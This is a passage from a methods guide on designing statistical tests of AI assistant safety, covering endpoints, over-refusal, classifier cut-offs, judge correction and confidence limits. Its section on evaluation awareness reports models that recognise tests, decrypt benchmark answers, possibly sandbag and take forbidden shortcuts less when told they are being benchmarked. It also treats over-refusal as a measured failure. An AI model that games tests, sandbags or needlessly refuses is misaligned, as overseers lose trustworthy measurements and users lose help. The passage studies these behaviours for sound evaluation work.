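The same issue arises with conversations. Suppose an assistant gives exactly one harmful reply in 3% of its ten-reply conversations and none in the rest. Its rate is 3% per conversation but 0.3% per reply, which is well above the boundary on the first measure and well below it on the second. The rate per conversation better indicates how many users will see a harmful reply. For deliberate misuse, the unit may have to be a whole attack campaign, such as eight hours of work by one skilled tester, because an attacker needs only one working answer to succeed, regardless of how many refusals came first.

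### Primary, secondary and surrogate endpoints

The primary endpoint determines the verdict, so an assistant that fails it fails the test even if it does well on a secondary endpoint. Secondary endpoints help people understand the result. For the self-harm test, they could include the rate for each type of event, the reply at which trouble began and the rate of any harm in five attempts. If several endpoints determine the verdict, the error rates may need correction.

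Evaluators often cannot measure the outcome they care about, because it is too rare, too slow or too dangerous to produce in a test. They then use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome. Cardiologists learned around 1990 that a surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial studied heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. Doctors had expected drugs that suppressed the irregular beats to save lives, but patients who took either of two such drugs died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

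AI safety evaluations often use a quiz score as a surrogate for real-world assistance. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four options: Vientiane, London, Paris and Rome. Picking Vientiane from that list takes much less knowledge than recalling it. Batalis makes the same point about biology tests. A model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may or may not be able to help a user find out why a real experiment failed.

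A surrogate can still be informative in one direction. If a model does badly on an easy biology quiz, despite a serious effort to get its best performance, it probably cannot guide a novice through harder laboratory work. A high score shows only that the quiz cannot rule out the danger. Evaluators should therefore specify in the plan which outcome the surrogate stands for and what evidence connects the two. Without that evidence, they should report a pass only as a pass on the quiz.

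The harmful-response rate is itself a surrogate for harm to people. Many harmful responses presumably hurt nobody, while a response that looks harmless to a reviewer may hurt someone whose situation the reviewer doesn't know.

### An assistant that refuses everything

An assistant that refuses every request, harmless or dangerous, passes the running example's test with a perfect score. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests, alongside compliance with harmful ones. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* explains that training a model to be more responsive can also make it more likely to behave harmfully, while training it too hard for harmlessness may make it withhold harmless information. Anthropic reported 45% fewer unnecessary refusals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and said it had kept strong safeguards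 against harmful content.

For the running example, the evaluators could draw a second set of 1,000 legitimate prompts that resemble harmful requests, such as a nurse asking for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller or a parent asking about the warning signs of self-harm. The plan might require the upper limit on the refusal rate to be below 5%, which allows at most 38 refusals. The assistant would have to pass on both endpoints.

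The second set also needs a check for wrong answers. Anthropic gives the example of a user who means no harm and asks for the appropriate dose of a drug, where the risk of unintended harm is high. An assistant that answered every such question confidently but wrongly would still have an over-refusal rate of zero.

Counts from live traffic are a weak substitute for a fixed set of prompts. In early testing of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 and said that the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The number of blocked requests can fall because the filter has stopped blocking harmless requests, because it now misses harmful ones, or because users have changed what they ask. To tell these apart, evaluators need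 to run both versions on the same prompts and measure how often each one blocks harmless requests and misses harmful ones.

### When the test prompts differ from real ones

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the rate for the test prompts, but it cannot show that real users send similar prompts. Suppose an assistant gives harmful responses to 0.2% of direct requests and 4% of requests that it play a role. Its overall rate is 0.39% if role-play makes up 5% of the test prompts, but 1.15% if it makes up 25% of requests in deployment. If the boundary lies between these rates, evaluators would wrongly pass the assistant even if they used 100,000 test prompts and estimated the 0.39% very precisely.

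In practice, an overall average can depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Of the 876 prompts in Larsen's study, 112 concerned copyright, and these drew full compliance 45.9% of the time. The 15 self-harm prompts were the most stable group. Someone interested in self-harm would learn little from the overall average, and not much more from the 15 prompts on that topic.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a bare model to testing a whole system and then several interacting agents.

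To reduce the mismatch, evaluators can draw prompts from recent logs, as in the self-harm example, and fix the share of each type in advance. They can also report the harm rate for each type, so that anyone who later learns the real mix can recalculate the overall rate. In the example above, a reader who knew that role-play made up 25% of requests could calculate the 1.15%. However, a new product has no logs, and no log contains attacks that people invent after the release. The plan should therefore name the users, languages and kinds of request to which a pass applies.

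### When the model recognises the test

Even perfectly representative requests may not be enough if the model notices that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* described cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also considers "sandbagging" possible, meaning that a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities.

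*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six OpenAI models respected warnings they met during a task less often in a test than in similar situations in real use. One might expect the opposite from a model that knows someone is checking. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

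The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to matter more than whether they knew they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct or an incorrect objective moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

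*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which another company's models behaved better when a line in the task said that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, picked the most telling wording from earlier tests and calls the result very tentative. Besides announcing a test, the added line hints at what the benchmark measures. The two studies give evaluators no general correction to apply, because even the direction of the effect differs between them.

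Knowing how often a model recognises a test is therefore not enough. In Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or higher means that researchers' readings of the model's internal state linked the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without it, nobody can use the 43% to adjust a harm rate.

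This problem affects a fixed boundary more than a ranking. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI notes that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to compare them. In the running example, the question is whether one assistant's harm rate is below 1%. Suppose the rate is 1.2% when the assistant does not suspect a test and 0.1% when it does, and that it suspects a test on 60% of test prompts but in only 10% of real conversations. Its overall harm rate would be 0.54% in the test and 1.09% in use.

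The plan can allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In the pilot, evaluators can record the model's guess about what each prompt is testing and remove obvious giveaways, such as invented company names or inconsistent replies from simulated tools. In the main test, they can add a line stating the test's purpose to a random half of the prompts, then base the verdict on the half with the higher upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful responses. Each half must then contain enough prompts for the model to pass on that half alone. Because harmful responses are rare near the pass-fail boundary, a difference between the halves will be hard to detect, and the plan should also compare a more common outcome, such as partial answers.

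It is better to keep every transcript in the primary endpoint and report results separately for transcripts in which the model mentions a test and those in which it doesn't. The prompts that look most artificial may also be the most extreme, so discarding the transcripts that mention a test would change the population and could lower the harm rate even if the model were no safer. Reporting the groups separately will still misclassify transcripts in which the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

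As a check outside the test, OpenAI has a new model continue de-identified conversations from real use. When an agent calls a tool during such a replay, another language model simulates the tool's response, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal that it is a test. OpenAI also expects newer models to recognize artificial environments that earlier ones took for real, so evaluators who reuse a test on a new version should rerun the pilot.

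## Fixing the operating point

Even after the evaluators have written down the endpoint, changing the judge's cut-off can change the count of harmful responses. Many judges and filters are classifiers that score each response, say from 0 for clearly harmless to 1 for clearly harmful, and the cut-off is the score at which a response counts as harmful. A response that scores 0.6 counts as harmful at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The plan has to fix the operating point, which consists of this cut-off and the assistant's settings.

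### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it does not flag, so a specificity of 99% means a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering the cut-off makes the classifier flag more harmful responses and more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off.

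Many papers report only the area under this curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. But a deployed classifier runs at one cut-off, and the AUC averages over all of them. Here are two invented filters that both have an AUC of 0.95:

| Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses flagged by filter A | Harmful responses flagged by filter B |
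|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 87% |
| 1% | 75% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 62% | under 1% |

Filter A scores many harmful responses far above almost any harmless one, while filter B clusters harmful responses a little above the typical harmless score. A company willing to block at most 1% of harmless responses would miss a quarter of the harmful ones with A and most of them with B. Both filters would pass a plan that required an AUC of at least 0.95. The plan should instead set boundaries for sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the company will use.

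### When harm is rare

The right cut-off also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the filter flags 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be harmful, and reviewers would read about 112 of them for each harmful one they found.

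If half the test set were harmful, 98.9% of the same filter's alarms would be true. This share, called the positive predictive value, is a poor guide to real use unless the test set has the same proportion of harm as real traffic. Evaluators should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity, then calculate the share of true alarms for the proportion of harm they expect in use.

To make half of the alarms true without losing sensitivity, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take more than 33,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. Whether the company needs such a low rate depends on what an alarm does. Having 112 alarms per harmful request may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the request to a slower and better classifier, but it is not acceptable if an alarm suspends the user's account.

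### Setting the cut-off on separate data

If a team places the cut-off just above the highest score among 100 harmless responses, the false-positive rate on those 100 will be zero, but on average about 1% of new harmless responses will score higher. The team therefore needs one set of labelled data to choose the cut-off and another to measure how well it works.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of adjustment to guarantee a false-alarm rate. The monitor scores a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the cut-off. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs, such as whole conversations, that set off the alarm at any point. The paper offers two guarantees, which are less alike than they sound.

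The weaker guarantee keeps the false-alarm rate below a target on average over the calibration sets a team might draw. With 1,000 safe conversations and a target of 1%, the team adds one to the number flagged, divides by 1,001 and checks that the result is no more than 1%, which allows at most nine flagged conversations. But a team has only one calibration set, and nearly half of such sets would give a cut-off whose true false-alarm rate is above 1%.

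The stronger guarantee requires an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate to stay within the target. With the exact 95% limit from the running example, the cut-off could flag at most four of the 1,000. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious limit. A team that will act on the guarantee, for example by promising customers a maximum rate of wrongly interrupted conversations, should choose the stronger one.

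Neither guarantee ensures that the monitor catches much harm. Using scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a dataset where people had tried to make a model misbehave. It caught nearly all unsafe outputs on another dataset, where the classifier had been trained for that specific task. The method can instead guarantee a maximum rate of missed harm, but it then raises more false alarms when the scores are poor.

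The targets would also have to be much stricter for ordinary traffic. In one experiment on mathematical reasoning, Schirmer and colleagues allowed false-alarm rates from 5% to 50%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms for every true one, even if the monitor caught every harmful conversation. The guarantees also assume that the calibration data resemble the deployment data, so they can stop holding when users change what they ask.

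### The IDx-DR trial

A 2017 medical trial of IDx-DR shows how to test a classifier at a frozen cut-off. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices and compared the software's output with expert grading (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*).

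The software had a pre-set cut-off and was locked before the trial. An outside company held the software, images and results, and the manufacturer had no access to them until the data were final. The expert graders and the statisticians could not see the software's outputs. The team did not look at the results early, and ran the analysis only after finishing the statistical analysis plan.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
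|---|---|---|
| Boundary for the lower confidence limit | 75% | 77.5% |
| Value assumed in planning | 85% | 82.5% |
| Planned sample | 149 people with the disease | 682 people without it |
| Analysed sample | 198 | 621 |
| Result (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

The trial could succeed only if both lower limits cleared their boundaries, with a one-sided error rate of 2.5% for each, and both did. The abstract, however, compares the results with 85% and 82.5%. The methods section shows that these were the alternative hypotheses, which Abràmoff and colleagues used to calculate the sample size. The abstract calls them "superiority endpoints", and the FDA calls them "performance thresholds" in its summary of the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*.

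The trial estimated sensitivity at 87.2%, with a lower limit of 81.8%, so it demonstrated a sensitivity above 75%, as planned, but not above 85%. For specificity, the lower limit is above both the boundary and the planning value. A plan should label these two values separately, because readers may otherwise confuse them.

Abràmoff and colleagues also checked whether missing data could have changed the result. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no expert grade. When the team assigned each of them a grade that contradicted the software, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, and both endpoints still passed. The software rejected the images of another 33 people because of poor quality, and ten of those people had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would give a sensitivity of about 83% and a lower limit near 77%, which is also above 75%.

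An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, where the algorithm's AUC was 0.980. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a lower figure in clinics because the expert graders worked from better photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and the patients were less selected. The grading standard alone can also change the result. According to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a Dutch study of IDx-DR found a sensitivity of 79% to 91%, depending on the standard used. The chat assistant's plan must therefore identify the human scoring rule used to check the judge, as well as the judge's cut-off.

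The trial also shows the effect of base rates. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that about 24% of the participants had the disease and that 73% of the positive results were correct. If only 1% had had the disease, about 8% of the positive results would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Temperature, instructions, tools and safeguards

The FDA's authorisation covers IDx-DR with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. A verdict on a language model likewise needs to specify the model's settings, since it may not hold for a different combination of temperature, hidden instructions, tools and safeguards. Language models are also less consistent than IDx-DR, which gave 23 of 24 people the same result every time when operators imaged each person ten times. The models in Larsen's study often answered the same prompt inconsistently.

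Suppose the assistant writes a harmful response to 2% of the test prompts, and a filter stops 80% of those responses. Users then see harmful responses to 0.4% of prompts. If the company later raises the filter's cut-off because customers complain about needless blocking, and the filter then stops only 40%, users see harmful responses to 1.2% of prompts. The product has crossed the boundary without any change to the model. The plan therefore has to state whether the filter is on and at what cut-off.

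Tools can also change the harm rate. An assistant with web search may find dangerous instructions that the model could not have written on its own. Business customers may write their own system prompts, so there may be no single prompt to test.

The evaluators can test one configuration and limit the claim to it. If customers can choose the settings, the evaluators can instead test several permitted configurations and base the pass-fail decision on the worst result, which makes it harder for an acceptable assistant to pass. They should not test at temperature 0 for convenience if customers will use temperature 1.

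### Correcting a judge that makes mistakes

Suppose the assistant's true harm rate is 0.5%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 1,000 responses, five are harmful and the judge flags four of them. It also wrongly flags about ten of the 995 harmless ones. The apparent harm rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and the assistant fails. Even an assistant that never gave a harmful response would collect about ten flags and pass less than 3% of the time.

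A judge can also make an unsafe assistant look safe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge above switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of about 4.8%. A judge with 50% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity switches at 0.2%. That second judge would make a true rate of 1.5% look like 0.85%, and the assistant would pass the 1,000-prompt test about 7% of the time, above the 5% cap on false passes.

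In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that evaluators can apply to judges. The apparent rate consists of the harmful responses that the judge catches plus the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.014 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.5%. The formula gives the right answer here because the example supplies the judge's exact error rates. In practice, people have to label a sample of responses to estimate them, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

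variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the apparent rate among n judged responses, r is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. The human-labelled sample contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses. A poor judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies every error in the numerator.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 responses, while people label a separate sample of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones. If every estimate equals its true value, the corrected rate is 0.5%, but its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.2%, so the assistant fails. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because almost all responses are harmless and a small error in the false-positive rate affects thousands of them.

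About 2,250 harmless labels would lower the limit to 1%, giving the assistant roughly an even chance of passing. Reaching 80% power would take nearly 9,000. Labelling the assistant's test responses directly, without the judge, would give the same power with about 2,000 labels. At a sensitivity of 80%, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.8% for correcting its results to require as few human labels as direct labelling.

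Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, none of seven judges gave a corrected estimate with less variance than human labels alone, though one judge did on an easier benchmark. Correction works best when the true rate is near 50%, so it is better suited to comparing which response people prefer than to testing for rare harm.

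Evaluators who still want to use a judge should have humans label many more harmless cases than harmful ones. In this example, a shortcut in the paper by Lee and colleagues suggests a ratio of about 16 to 1, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both close to 100%. The variance formula itself gives a ratio of about 50 to 1.

With too few labels, the corrected rate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Its judge correctly rejected 91 of 94 pairs, so any apparent rate below 3.2% becomes zero. In a safety test, that rule would hide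 the rates that matter, so the plan should base the verdict on the upper limit instead.

Another approach is to adjust the boundary instead of the apparent rate. With the judge in the example, a true harm rate of 1% would appear as 1.79%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the assistant could pass with up to about 157 flags in 10,000 responses. Allowing for the uncertainty from 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful labels lowers that maximum to about 123. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would get about 140 flags, too many to pass. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) develop a test of this kind and prove that it keeps the false-pass rate under its cap even with a limited sample. This protection reduces the test's power when the judge is poor or the labels are few.

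All of these corrections assume that the judge has the same error rates on the assistant's responses as on the human-labelled ones. If specificity were 98.5% on the assistant instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be about 1.1% when the true rate was 0.5%. The proportion of harmful responses can differ between the two sets without invalidating the corrections. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that proportion, the average bias of the Rogan and Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore add harmful responses from an older model to the labelled sample, provided the judge is no better at recognising them than at recognising the new assistant's harmful responses.

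Labelling more responses from the older model would not test that condition. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that labelling more than the 288 items in its own audit would have narrowed the interval without showing that the error rates carried over to the target data. At least some of the labelled responses should therefore come from the assistant under test, at the settings in the plan. Labellers should not see the judge's verdict. The labelling form in the recommender study displayed it, which can pull human labels towards the judge's and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

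## Turning a confidence interval into a verdict

So far, every result that wasn't a pass has counted as a fail, whether the assistant was clearly dangerous or the test was too small to tell. A three-way rule separates these cases. The assistant passes if the upper confidence limit on its harm rate is below the boundary, and fails if the lower limit is above it. If the boundary lies between the two limits, the result is inconclusive.

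With 1,000 prompts, a 1% boundary and exact one-sided 95% limits, the assistant passes with up to 4 harmful responses. It fails with 16 or more, since 16 is the smallest count that puts the lower limit above 1%. A count from 5 to 15 is inconclusive. An assistant with a true rate of 1.5% would fail about 43% of the time and get an inconclusive result about 57% of the time.

A larger test gives fewer inconclusive results. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the three-way rule to AI agents. In its example, an agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs and has succeeded in 90%. The agent passes only if the lower limit of the confidence interval is above 85%. That limit is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs the limit is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

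### What an inconclusive result leads to

The plan has to specify what the company will do after an inconclusive result. If managers may release the assistant anyway, one with a true rate of 1.5% will reach the public in about 57% of evaluations, and one with a true rate of exactly 1% in about 95%. The 5% cap on false passes would then no longer limit how often the company releases an unsafe assistant.

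In the running example, only a pass leads to release. For an update, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) proposes keeping the existing model whenever the evidence for the new one is inadequate. The company can then repair the new version or run a larger test under a new plan, with fresh prompts. It cannot keep adding prompts until the result becomes conclusive, because ordinary confidence limits assume a sample size fixed in advance.

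The plan also has to define "fail", because three-way rules define it differently. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of a model that chooses from a list of options, counts a result as a fail whenever the observed value is on the wrong side of the threshold. Under that rule, 11 harmful responses in 1,000 would be a fail instead of an inconclusive result. An acceptable assistant with a true rate of 0.9% would fail about 29% of the time, compared with 2% when the interval's lower limit has to be above the boundary. The choice doesn't affect false passes, but it matters if a fail has consequences of its own, such as a public notice.

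### Why the observed rate is not enough

A rule that looked only at the observed rate would pass the assistant with up to nine harmful responses in 1,000. The table shows how often each rule would pass an assistant:

| True harm rate | Passes if the observed rate is below 1% | Passes if the upper limit is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | over 99% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 44% |
| 1.0% | 46% | 2.9% |
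| 1.2% | 24% | 0.7% |
| 1.5% | 7% | under 0.1% |

The observed-rate rule appeals to developers because it rarely holds back a good assistant. But it passes an assistant at the boundary nearly half the time, and it gives less protection when the test is smaller. With 100 prompts, an assistant with a true rate of 1.5% has a 22% chance of giving no harmful responses and passing.

### Four ways to calculate the limit

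The limit also depends on the formula. The normal approximation, which many evaluators use, takes the observed rate p from n responses and adds a multiple of its standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary from one test to another:

upper limit = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 95% limit. The formula works well when a test produces plenty of both harmful and harmless responses. If there are no harmful responses, p, the standard error and the upper limit are all zero, so an assistant could pass a 1% boundary after a single harmless response.

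The Wilson method avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the observed count, and by using each candidate rate's own standard error. It is still an approximation. The exact binomial method from the running example, also called Clopper-Pearson, keeps false passes within the cap for any sample size, as long as the responses are independent. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each harm rate was before the test, and updates it with the data. These are the one-sided upper limits for 1,000 prompts:

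| Method | 0 harmful | 4 harmful | 5 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.00% | 0.73% | 0.87% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.89% | 1.02% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.30% | 0.91% | 1.05% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.30% | 0.91% | 1.05% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.19% | 0.84% | 0.98% |

With five harmful responses, the assistant passes under two of the methods. The uniform prior gives equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to rates near either end, so a Bayesian plan has to specify which prior it uses.

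In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated evaluations. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations of each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the test's own data, also did poorly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

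The miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% understates the problem for rare harms, because most of the simulated accuracies were far from 0 and 1. At a true harm rate of 1%, the normal approximation would falsely pass the assistant 37% of the time with 100 prompts, 20% with 300 and 6.6% with 1,000. The approximation's reliability depends on the expected number of harmful responses, which at this rate is only about ten in 1,000 prompts.

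Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact ones are too cautious, which is sensible advice for error bars on a benchmark score. For a verdict on rare harm, the exact method is the better default because its error rate stays within the stated limit at every true rate of harm, whereas the others meet that limit only on average. Under the Wilson method, for example, an assistant could pass a 1% boundary with no harmful responses to 268 prompts. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would do this 6.8% of the time.

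### The rule of three

When a test finds no harmful responses, evaluators can work out the exact limit by hand. If the true rate is p, the probability of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 harmless responses the limit is about 0.3%, and after 100 it is about 3%.

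For a 1% boundary, the rule of three gives 300 prompts, and the exact minimum is 299. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no harmful responses is 5.004% with 298 prompts and 4.954% with 299, so no smaller test can pass the assistant under the running example's rule. With 299 prompts, a single harmful response means the assistant doesn't pass, so an assistant with a true rate of 0.3% would pass only about 41% of the time.

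A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of interval. None of their 4,000 simulated upgrades released a harmful model, and they report an upper limit of 0.092%, noting that this does not prove the risk is zero.

The rule also assumes independent observations. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether AI agents that refuse a request in words also avoid the forbidden action. As a check, each model was also given legitimate requests, to count how often it took a forbidden action anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of 648 runs, with a reported interval of 0% to 1%. But the 648 runs came from 12 scenarios, repeated under different instructions and settings. If all runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the upper limit would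 be about 26%. The appropriate upper limit for new scenarios is somewhere between 1% and 26%.

### When responses come in groups

The design effect measures how much precision evaluators lose because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. It is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of the estimated rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses in each cluster. The intra-cluster correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if responses in the same cluster are no more alike than responses from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. If responses are clustered by prompt, an assistant that responds harmfully one time in five to 2% of prompts, and never to the rest, has a ρ of about 0.2.

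Suppose the evaluators send 200 prompts, collect five responses to each and find 4 harmful responses among the 1,000. They can approximate the limit by dividing both the count and the sample by the design effect before applying the exact method:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.91% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 556 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 333 | 1.6% |
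| 1 | 5.0 | 200 | 2.2% |

The assistant would pass if the evaluators ignored the grouping, and would get an inconclusive result at a ρ of just 0.2.

Much of current practice in AI evaluation goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from all the questions that evaluators might have asked, and calculates clustered standard errors when related questions come in groups. The method needs no assumed ρ:

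clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × the sum, over every ordered pair of scores from the same cluster, of (first score − mean) × (second score − mean)

If two responses to a prompt are both much more harmful than average, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If scores in a cluster are unrelated, these products roughly cancel out.

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test; 1.88 times on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages; and 3.05 times on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Squaring the last ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

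When every score is zero, the clustered formula fails in the same way as the ordinary one, giving a standard error of zero because every product in it is zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that neither ordinary nor clustered errors gave reliable intervals in small grouped samples, whereas a Bayesian model of the groups did. After a run with no harmful responses, evaluators can count prompts rather than responses. If 200 prompts with five responses each produce no harm, the upper limit on the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in five is 1.49%. The rate of harm per response cannot be higher than that share, so 1.49% is a valid upper limit for it too, whatever the value of ρ.

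*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real results. One dataset contains many variants of each mathematics template, with a ρ of 0.74. When 100 problems came from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Widening them by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other templates, restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated designs. The correction did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%, so it may also fail for evaluations whose endpoint is any harm in several attempts.

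For coding tasks grouped by software project, Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04, but even that can matter when groups are large. If evaluators make 1,000 attack prompts by putting 100 topics into each of ten jailbreak templates, a ρ of 0.04 gives a design effect of about 5, so the 1,000 prompts would provide only as much information as about 200 independent prompts.

### Four kinds of claim

The running example makes a claim about one system, but a company with a product on the market may want to compare a new version with the old one. Suppose it runs both versions on the same 4,000 prompts. The old version gives 20 harmful responses (0.5%) and the new one gives 24 (0.6%). Both versions give a harmful response on 12 prompts, only the new one does on another 12, and only the old one does on 8.

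The observed difference is 0.1 percentage points. For paired results like these, the standard error depends on the prompts where the versions disagree. If b prompts draw harm only from the new version and c only from the old one, it is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

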